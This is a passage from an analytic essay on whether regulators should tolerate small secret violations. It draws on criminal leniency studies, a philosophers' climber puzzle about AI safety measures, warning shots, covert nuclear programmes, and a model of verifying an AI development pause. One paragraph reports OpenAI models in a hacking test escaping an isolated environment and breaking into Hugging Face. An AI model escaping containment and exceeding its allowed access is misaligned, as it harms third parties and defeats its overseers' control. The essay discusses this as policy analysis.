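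The police may also treat people with records more harshly, which would produce more complaints without more crime. Agan and colleagues found that the reduction among first-time defendants was clearest for offences with victims, where officers have less choice about whether to act, which suggests that behaviour did change. A larger weakness is that the prosecutor's name was missing in two-thirds of the eligible cases, although several checks suggest that the gaps were close to random.

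Comparing defendants in this way shows how leniency affects the person who receives it, but not how it affects everyone else. All the defendants lived under the same general policy, so the comparison can't show whether the county's average leniency tempted other people to offend. The chain-store game and the tipping models are mostly about those other people. Some evidence on them comes from 2019, when Rachael Rollins took office as district attorney after promising not to prosecute most minor non-violent offences. The share of such cases that prosecutors dropped rose from 36 per cent to about 42 per cent, and reported crime doesn't seem to have increased as a result. But the increase in dropped cases was small, and the pandemic cut short the period that Agan and colleagues could study.

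The Massachusetts results suggest that a regulator can go easy on first offenders without making their behaviour worse, particularly if they have a licence, a job or a good name to protect, but the results don't support continued leniency for people who keep offending. Nyborg and Telle describe the same pattern, in which regulators warn violators first and prosecute those who don't respond.

The evidence from New York and Massachusetts doesn't show whether a regulator should conceal what it has detected. The defendants in Massachusetts knew that the police had caught them and that a prosecutor had let them go. In New York, officers made fewer stops, so they probably detected fewer minor offences. A proper test would need a record of what violators did after a regulator detected them without their knowledge. Riot could collect such a record because it delays its bans for cheating. It could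 then check whether the players it has detected cheat more flagrantly the longer it waits.

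## Can a small failure be relied on to stay small and to teach caution?

If a regulator tolerates a small secret laboratory, it can't undo any damage the laboratory does as easily as Riot can undo a cheater's. The regulator is relying on the project to stay contained, but a project designed to be small can still go badly wrong.

### When a small project gets out of hand

In the earlier example of a regulator with long or short reach, a completed small project always did harm of 1. Suppose instead that each one has a probability e of getting out of hand and doing harm of 100, as much as a successful large project. Its expected harm is then

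(1 − e) × 1 + e × 100 = 1 + 99e.

With one experimenter, this is the expected harm under tolerance. A regulator that intervenes allows the small project only if its reach is short, and the experimenter then tries a large one too, so the expected harm under intervention is 35.5 + 49.5e. Tolerance does less harm when e is below about 0.70.

This limit is surprisingly high for a violation described as contained. A regulator with short reach can't stop the small project under either policy, so tolerance lets one extra project through only when the regulator's reach is long, which is half the time.

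The limit falls quickly if tolerance attracts other experimenters, just as leniency in an earlier example drew in people who would have complied. If n experimenters run a small project under tolerance, where intervention would have faced only one, tolerance does less harm when

n × (1 + 99e) < 35.5 + 49.5e.

| Experimenters under tolerance | Tolerance does less harm if e is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 per cent |
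| 2 | 23 per cent |
| 5 | 6.8 per cent |
| 10 | 2.7 per cent |
| 20 | 0.8 per cent |
| 36 | (never) |

Doubling either the number of experimenters (n) or the chance that each one's project escapes (e) doubles the expected number of escapes, n × e. If e is 5 per cent, tolerating one experimenter leads to expected harm of about 6, compared with 38 under intervention. Tolerating ten raises expected harm to about 60, with a 40 per cent chance that at least one project escapes. A regulator that checks only whether each project looks safe can therefore approve all ten even though intervention would lead to less expected harm.

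It would also struggle to estimate e. If the true risk were 2.7 per cent, 110 small projects in a row would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no escape. Tolerating 110 projects to gather evidence would do harm of 110 even if nothing went wrong, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as accident records at legal laboratories.

Those records probably understate the risk. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book that calls for a halt to the most advanced AI research, notes that dangerous pathogens leaked from laboratories fairly regularly even under existing safety rules. A secret laboratory has no safety inspector, and its staff have a reason to delay calling for help because the call would expose them. If the regulator keeps its tolerance of small violations secret, the staff don't know that they could call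 safely.

### The doomed climber

The learning version of the argument for tolerance holds that a small early failure can be useful. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue for preferring early failures, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk. It would improve her grip and get her higher, but she would still fall, and the higher fall could kill her rather than break a few bones.

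They suggest that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure is certain to happen, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. One shouldn't do something that one expects to make things worse.

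It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion most people will find hard to believe. The fourth premise is difficult to give up, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of the first three.

Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of years the system has been growing. Without a safety measure it fails in year 3, for a harm of 9, and with one it fails in year 6, for a harm of 36. If failure is certain, the measure quadruples the harm. But if the measure has a more than 75 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected harm is below 9 and the measure is worth having. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first premise.

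Cappelen and colleagues call people who deny that premise optimists, and answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. If the measure delayed failure until year 30, when the harm would be 900, it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of preventing that failure. They doubt that anyone can achieve this, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. More powerful AI might help with safety. But even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later that happened, the greater the harm would be.

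These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make a failure that kills 10,000 people certain, particularly if governments might stop the technology before it becomes that powerful.

One objection to the second premise is that the fall could be softened, either by putting a net under the climber or by fixing handles to the rock that she can grab on the way down. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles could be a great idea, since she might climb higher and still get hurt less. But they warn that softening measures can also make the timing of failure less predictable, which increases the expected harm when harm rises steeply. In the example with squared harm, a failure in year 5 does harm of 25, while a failure that is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does harm of 34 on average. The premise also stops applying once a fall would be fatal, because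 extra height then makes no difference.

Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as a challenge to their third premise, but it challenges the second, because saving the village makes the first disaster worse and the world as a whole better.

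They answer that the disasters may not be independent, since losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Counting only lives, the village's destruction would have to cut the town's risk by more than about 7 percentage points for the expected number of lives saved to exceed the 2,000 lost. This is the comparison in premise 4 of the argument for tolerance, and it requires knowing how people respond to disasters.

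This argument doesn't involve deterrence or signalling, because the climber falls whatever she believes about the person with the chalk. It also gives a tolerant regulator less support than it might seem to, because chalk keeps a dangerous climb going, whereas shutting down a laboratory is like taking the climber off the rock at four feet. A commenter on *AI safety*, a LessWrong post about the paper, similarly objected that the climbing example is a very poor fit for a halt to AI development, the main safety measure that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for. The argument does count against half-measures, such as making an illegal laboratory repair its ventilation and then leaving it running, because these, like the chalk, let the dangerous activity continue.

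### Who learns from a failure?

A small failure is more valuable if people learn from it, as they did from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. According to If Anyone Builds It, NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The redesigned spacecraft worked on fifteen of the next sixteen missions. If Anyone Builds It contrasts the engineers with alchemists, who saw their colleagues go mad but couldn't tell which of their substances was the poison.

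A failure in a secret project is unlikely to teach the public as much. The experimenter has strong reasons to hide it, so no outside investigator examines it and other experimenters may never hear of it. The experimenter learns the most, and the lesson may be how to run the project properly next time. An illegal laboratory that poisons two of its own workers might shut down, or it might buy better filters and double its output.

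One reply to the learning argument is that the larger failure may be the one that teaches caution. A climber who falls four feet may only get a bruise and learn nothing, whereas one who breaks an ankle will think again. Cappelen and colleagues consider this reply and answer that if the chalk makes one climb worse, it makes each later climb worse as well. But this misses the point, because a climber who has learned her lesson may not make the later climbs. They admit that they have no decisive argument against the extreme version, in which the larger fall ends all climbing for good.

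A failure that frightens people enough to make them cautious may therefore be too large to be worth allowing, and the regulator can't control how large a failure will be.

### Would a small AI disaster serve as a warning?

People who worry about AI have argued over whether small disasters would work as warning shots. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, as saying that the head of one AI company expects no effective government action until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative is that governments do nothing and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe follows.

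*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out the conditions under which a disaster would lead to more caution. The disaster has to be likely to happen, and to happen while there is still time to act. It has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development rather than more. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. If a disaster had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of these eight conditions, independently of the others, it would have only about a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all.

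Even a one-in-six chance of averting a catastrophe is worth a great deal, so a low success rate alone wouldn't defeat the argument. The bigger problem is that a disaster can also push people in the wrong direction.

People may blame the wrong thing for a small failure. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder still to show that someone had used AI to design a virus. Even if investigators could show it, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that many people would conclude that the world needs better AI to fight pandemics. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. It argues for preparing in advance, since a minor AI disaster might likewise help politicians who already had a ban in mind.

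People may also get used to small disasters. If each one is only slightly worse than the last, none comes as a shock, and a tolerant regulator would be producing such a series. The attention an incident gets also depends little on its technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression abroad. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the petrol queues and panic buying led the White House to get involved.

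Or the small disaster may be too unlike the large one to teach caution about it. If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. People could then fix the weakness that caused it and carry on. This objection is strongest where the large danger is of a different kind. A small virus leak shows fairly well how a large one would happen, but a chatbot that helps a criminal reveals little about how a far more capable system would behave.

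All three problems came up after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several experts told Kahn and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*) that the incident might finally move governments to act, and the day after OpenAI's announcement two members of Congress proposed requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that this response blames the power of the models when the company had been careless, and that outside audits and liability rules would fit the facts better. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that similar signs over the previous nine months had drawn little response, and suggests that this incident drew more partly because the AI companies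 themselves stressed its importance. It was less of a surprise inside OpenAI, where a member of staff told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" (quoted in Saunders, *AIPolitics 25*).

So warnings can produce a quick reaction, though not reliably the right one. But this warning didn't depend on tolerance, since it came despite the company's efforts at containment. Tolerance deserves credit only for warnings that would not have happened without it.

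A regulator may also be able to teach the same lesson by stopping a project and publicising what it found. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists foiled attacks, near misses and alarming demonstrations as possible warnings. These may frighten people less than a disaster would, but they can happen without anyone dying. However, publicity conflicts with the information version of the argument for tolerance, because a regulator can't keep a small violation quiet and also use it to alarm the public.

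### Harm as a lesson

Even if a small disaster would teach caution, a regulator might have no right to allow it. Unlike the climber, who chose a risk to herself, the villagers had no choice about the risk they face. A regulator that could save them but lets them die so that others will be more careful is using them to teach a lesson.

Any regulator with a limited budget lets some harm happen, and most people accept that. In the information version, the harm is also an unwanted side effect, in this case of keeping a secret. The learning version, however, works only if someone gets hurt, or at least badly frightened. Many moral philosophers think it is worse to intend a harm as a means than to foresee it as a side effect, and a public body whose job is to protect people can't easily defend itself by saying that it only allowed the harm.

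Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that 2,000 deaths are better than 30,000, which would have some force if the regulator knew that the smaller disaster would prevent the larger one. But the regulator can only guess whether the political response would protect the town, so it would be sacrificing people in the village, whose deaths are certain, for a lesson that others may not learn.

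The policy would also have to stay secret from the people it was supposed to teach. If the public discovered that the regulator had known about the project and let it go ahead, much of the anger would fall on the regulator instead of on the dangerous work. The objection is much weaker when only the experimenters are at risk, or when the damage is to property and the regulator can pay for it.

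## What do states do when they detect a covert programme?

Governments have sometimes known about a dangerous secret project and had to decide whether to let it continue. Many of the best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons. Arms control is the closest real setting to what the argument for tolerance describes. The experimenters are states working in secret, and the regulator is usually another state with good intelligence, sometimes acting through an international inspectorate.

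### Detection without a response

Around 1960, much of the debate about arms control concerned how to detect violations. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this neglected what happens after a violation is detected. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He brought the issue to a wider audience in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) revisited in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*.

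Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating on a treaty and lose 30 if there were a response, and inspectors would detect the cheating 90 per cent of the time. If the state puts the chance of a response to detected cheating at 20 per cent, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.4, so it cheats. Perfect inspection would raise that loss only to 6. With inspection unchanged, a 50 per cent chance of a response would raise it to 13.5, more than the state would gain by cheating.

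The kind of response also matters. Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military balance from measures that leave the violator worse off than before. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 10 to the violator, and the injured side responds to a detected one only by restoring the balance, so that the violator gains and loses nothing. Even with 90 per cent detection, cheating is worth 1 on average. A response that also left the violator worse off by a little over 1.1 would be enough to deter it.

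But a state that punishes a violator has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race. Iklé expected injured states to hesitate, because they might have long-term policies that mattered more than countering one violation. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would be hard to sustain.

Roberts describes a further difficulty with treaties that have many members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. A small violation usually threatens even fewer countries, so a coalition against it is harder to build. The lack of a response may then look like a policy of tolerance when the enforcers have failed to agree.

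States can also respond to one violation and tolerate another. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says the first Trump administration ended a treaty on intermediate-range missiles after Russia violated it. But the United States kept to the limits of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in February 2026. It did so despite what the institute describes as Russian violations and an illegal suspension in 2023. This restraint was public, so it did not hide what American intelligence could detect.

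### Which violations have to be found?

No inspection system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. The foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification frames this as a question of how large a hidden violation would have to be to matter militarily.

*The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) reports a standard definition of effective verification that the American diplomat Paul Nitze gave the Senate in 1988. Verification is effective if it would detect any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to deny the violator the benefit. Under this definition, a monitor may miss a violation that changes nothing militarily, but finding a serious one after the violator has benefited is too late.

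The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, bans nuclear test explosions of any size, but its negotiators designed the monitoring network around a yield of 1 kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The network turned out to be more sensitive than that. In 2006, when less than 60 per cent of its stations were sending data, more than twenty stations detected a North Korean test that most estimates put at 500 to 700 tons.

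According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the network's seismic stations could by 2012 detect explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, at least if the tester took no special steps to hide them. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit a suspected site and would probably find evidence of any explosion above about 0.1 kilotons, provided they knew roughly where to look and nobody obstructed them.

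The importance of the remaining gap depends on what a state could learn from a very small test. A panel of scientists considered this in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* summarises the panel's findings that countries with little experience of nuclear weapons couldn't advance their knowledge by testing below 1 kiloton without detection, and that countries with long experience might manage to hide a small test but would gain little from it.

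The National Research Council committee reached a similar view ten years later. It couldn't identify any significant advantage to a state from tests below 1 ton. Such tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its existing weapons, but probably wouldn't let it develop new strategic capabilities. But the committee thought a single larger test could be valuable, for instance to a new nuclear state that wanted to confirm its first design.

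States have also usually needed several tests before they trusted a weapon, which gives monitors more chances to notice one. Monitors with only a 30 per cent chance of noticing each small test would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one in a series of six.

This is good support for part of premise 4 of the argument for tolerance, because here specialists have worked out how much harm a small violation can do. But although the standard allows monitors to miss small violations, it doesn't call for governments to ignore the ones they find. James Baker, the US secretary of state, added in 1991 that monitors should also be able to detect marginal violations, even if these pose no immediate risk. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes a 1974 agreement that went further than tolerance, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons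 and so leaving smaller ones legal.

Judging whether a violation is significant is also partly political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that supporters of arms control wrongly dismissed Soviet violations as irrelevant. It argued that many were militarily significant and that the Soviet Union had not been deterred from committing them. The foreword to Krass's book observes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. A regulator that promises to tolerate only insignificant violations will face the same argument about significance each time it finds a violation.

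### When exposure spreads the violation

When a government finds a serious violation, the usual advice is to publicise it, so that other states can punish the violator and trust that they will hear about cheating. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicity sometimes leads to more violations, in two ways.

Learning of violations can lead other states to break the rule for two reasons. First, when states learn how common violations are, they expect less disgrace if they commit one themselves, which resembles Popitz's point about hidden rule-breaking. Second, a state that learns of a rival's secret weapons programme may want weapons of its own out of fear, however strongly it supports the rule.

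The model has three states. One may violate the rule. The second, an enforcer, sees whether it does and decides whether to reveal a violation. The third, which learns of a violation only if the enforcer reveals it, then decides whether to violate the rule too. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and is slightly worse off if it hides a violation. In equilibrium, it hides one only if the violator wouldn't give in to pressure and the third state would comply if it didn't know about the violation but not if it did.

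For example, suppose the enforcer loses 10 for each state that violates and another 1 if it hides a violation. Publicity has a 10 per cent chance of making the violator give up, and otherwise leads an average of 0.6 other states to start programmes. The enforcer then loses an average of 0.9 × (10 + 6) = 14.4 if it publicises the violation, and 10 + 1 = 11 if it hides it. If the violator had a 50 per cent chance of giving up, publicity would be better, with an average loss of 8. Publicity would also be better if that chance stayed at 10 per cent but an average of only 0.1 other states followed, since the average loss would be 9.9.

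Carnegie and Carson tested this on thirteen cases of American responses to secret nuclear weapons programmes. The programmes were all active after the norm against new nuclear states emerged in the late 1960s, and the states running them hadn't openly tested or announced a weapon. Some of these states never joined the NPT, but American officials treated the norm as applying to them too. The researchers left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents were still secret, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other states did.

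| | Violator likely to give in | Violator unlikely to give in |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |
| Others likely to follow | Publicised: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

The United States hid the violation in all five cases where the model predicts it would, and in none of the other eight. "Publicised" here includes telling other governments in private and authorising officials to leak, so the United States could publicise South Korea's programme without denouncing an ally.

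Declassified records show that by 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Threats to reduce American support and offers of security guarantees had failed to stop the programme, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way of forcing Israel to give it up. Officials feared that Arab states would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection and later build weapons themselves. They also feared that countries further away would be less willing to join the NPT, which was new and had few members.

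In July 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon met Israeli prime minister Golda Meir, and the two governments agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. Nixon probably also promised not to press Israel to join the treaty if it neither tested nor declared a weapon. The *New York Times* reported on the arsenal the next year, but officials had expected leaks. They hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' programmes by five to ten years.

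The United States had more leverage over South Korea. American officials detected South Korea's programme in 1975 and recommended a direct, early and firm approach. They threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for its nuclear industry conditional on the country joining the NPT. South Korea had suspended the programme by the end of 1976.

Carnegie and Carson's explanation fits all thirteen cases, which is impressive, but they relied on American officials' own assessments to judge how likely each violator was to give in. An official who wanted to protect an ally had a reason to write that pressure was useless. Carnegie and Carson reply that the United States also hid programmes in India and Iraq, which weren't allies, but they concede that other motives could explain the decision on Pakistan. The documents, including a 1975 CIA study that described an advantage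 in states keeping their nuclear status ambiguous, are strong evidence of what officials believed. They can't show how many other countries would have built weapons if the United States had revealed what it knew.

### Hidden from whom?

These cases support the idea that a visible response can lead to further violations, but they give little support to tolerating small ones. The United States was hiding the violation from other states. Israel knew that the Americans knew, so their silence didn't leave Israel uncertain about American intelligence. The information version of the argument depends on that uncertainty.

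The United States tolerated the larger violation. It stopped opposing Israel's programme after that programme had probably already succeeded, but acted firmly against South Korea's at an early stage. Carnegie and Carson note that American leverage was typically greater when a programme was less advanced. If so, a regulator that monitors a small project but lets it grow may later be unable to stop it.

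Governments can also keep a programme out of the news while pressing its owner in private to give it up, which Carnegie and Carson note is especially likely early on. Their five hidden cases therefore can't be assumed to be cases of tolerance. To test tolerance, we would need to know whether the enforcer had stopped objecting in private as well, and what the violator did next. Secrecy can also weaken the private pressure, since a violator may threaten to go public if the enforcer pushes too hard.

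The policy also does harm in the longer term, because other states learn that silence doesn't mean compliance. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour has a secret weapons programme, and that the enforcer would certainly detect one. If the enforcer reveals every violation, silence lowers the state's estimate to zero. If the enforcer hides half of them, silence lowers it only to 11 per cent. A nervous state might then start its own programme, even if its neighbour has none.

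The enforcer would like to promise to reveal everything, but Carnegie and Carson explain that it can't do so credibly, because once it finds a violation that it can't reverse and that others would copy, it has a strong reason to stay quiet. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced and that the United States had kept quiet about it. Governments then strengthened the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had previously visited only the facilities that states chose to declare. Carnegie and Carson think fear of such concealment may have been part of the reason.

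### Protecting the source

Sometimes a government would like to expose a violation but keeps quiet to protect its source. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) examines this problem. A satellite picture or an intercepted message may prove that a state is building a secret plant, but publishing it can show the violator which satellite to hide from or which telephone to stop using. This reason for silence is much closer to the information version of the argument.

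The same problem affects the test ban. The National Research Council found that American monitoring was better than the international network's, but that the secrecy of the American data limited its use in diplomacy. When the United States doesn't want to share its own data, it can point to the network's, which everyone can see. Public monitoring is therefore useful even to a state that already knows what happened, much as a reconnaissance plane let the Allies explain an attack without revealing that it was based on Enigma.

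Secrecy also makes an accusation less convincing. Iklé thought evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. According to Roberts, American allies came to doubt evidence from Washington, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

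Carnegie and Carson argue that an international agency can solve much of this problem if it can keep secrets. A government gives the agency intelligence, which the agency analyses and acts on without sharing it widely. For example, an inspector might ask to visit a building without explaining why. Using new data on disclosures to the IAEA and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases, they found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

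The fall in suspected facilities is the more important result, because it suggests that the extra intelligence had an effect beyond giving the agency more information. It is also harder to interpret, because the agency gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, which may account for some of the fall, and because a count of suspected facilities leaves out any that nobody suspected.

If the result holds, it weakens the case for tolerance, because a regulator that fears exposing its methods can share what it knows with a body able to act on it discreetly instead of tolerating the violation. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) argues that such sharing is dangerous for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates, but ultimately critical to effective verification. Carnegie and Carson add that sharing gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the inspectorate,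 because they choose which violators to report and could name their enemies but not their friends.

### Secret projects under an AI agreement

Proposals to limit advanced AI by treaty raise many of the same questions. Plan A, published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In this scenario, they pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

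Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises how the two countries would check on each other during the pause. Each would declare its compute, meaning the chips and data centres it uses to develop AI. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Training runs could take place only in audited clusters of chips, and research would be open to scrutiny. These measures are mostly for finding secret projects. Gan asks whether a country that finds one would still have time to respond.

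In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader remains paused until it discovers this and gets its own programme running again. To restart while still ahead, the leader needs

min(D + ℓ, R) < T.

Here D is the time needed to detect the secret project, ℓ is the time needed to restart, R is the time left until the pause ends anyway, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up. If the pause still has a long time to run, this means detection and restarting together must take less time than catching up.

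At the start of the pause, the catch-up time, T, is 12 months. This is longer than the six-month lag because the follower gets much of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these are left as it gets closer. T shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. After a year, T is only 8.6 months. A monitor that needs ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

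The condition doesn't include time for watching a project after detecting it, but that is easy to add. If detection takes four months and restarting takes two, the leader can watch for less than T − 6 months.

| Months into the pause when the secret project starts | Months needed to catch up | Months available for watching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
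| 24 | 5.7 | none |

By the second year, waiting to protect a source or learn more about the project would use up most of the time available to respond, and by the end of that year even an immediate response would come too late. The leader usually won't know exactly when the project began, so it can't be sure how much time it has left. Unlike Riot after a delayed ban, a country that has fallen behind may not be able to repair the damage.

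Gan also works out how much monitoring would deter a secret project. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the rival does and the race resumes. If P is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 × (1 − P) + 1.0 × P ≤ 2.5,

so P has to be at least about 32 per cent. The two countries need more frequent findings to keep P that high as the window gets shorter, and more monitoring costs more. At Gan's baseline cost, they will pay for enough of it only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is true for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that the agreement can't work even at the start.

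A 32 per cent chance of detection is surprisingly low, and it is enough only if the follower weighs the risk as the model assumes. If the follower went ahead anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. This would cost each country 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each than racing. A regulator worried about a rare and reckless experimenter needs much better detection than one that only has to make cheating not worth the risk.

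Iklé's question also applies to this model, because deterrence depends on the leader being willing to restart. In the main example the leader is willing, since restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than race, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

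The dates depend heavily on the values Gan chose, which are illustrations, not estimates. The model also treats catching up with the paused leader as a decisive success, but in Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes during a three-year pause still doesn't reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the leader restarts and passes it again. The leader has more time to watch and wait if a temporary lead brings no lasting advantage, and less if the two countries start closer together. For example, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months.

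Gan's model can't show whether intervening would teach violators too much about the monitors, because detection ends the game and no violator can use what it revealed to plan another project. The monitoring cost also covers only resources, and leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. But the secret project in the model is the early part of a large violation, rather than a small, contained one that might lead to it, and each month of tolerance brings the project closer to completion.
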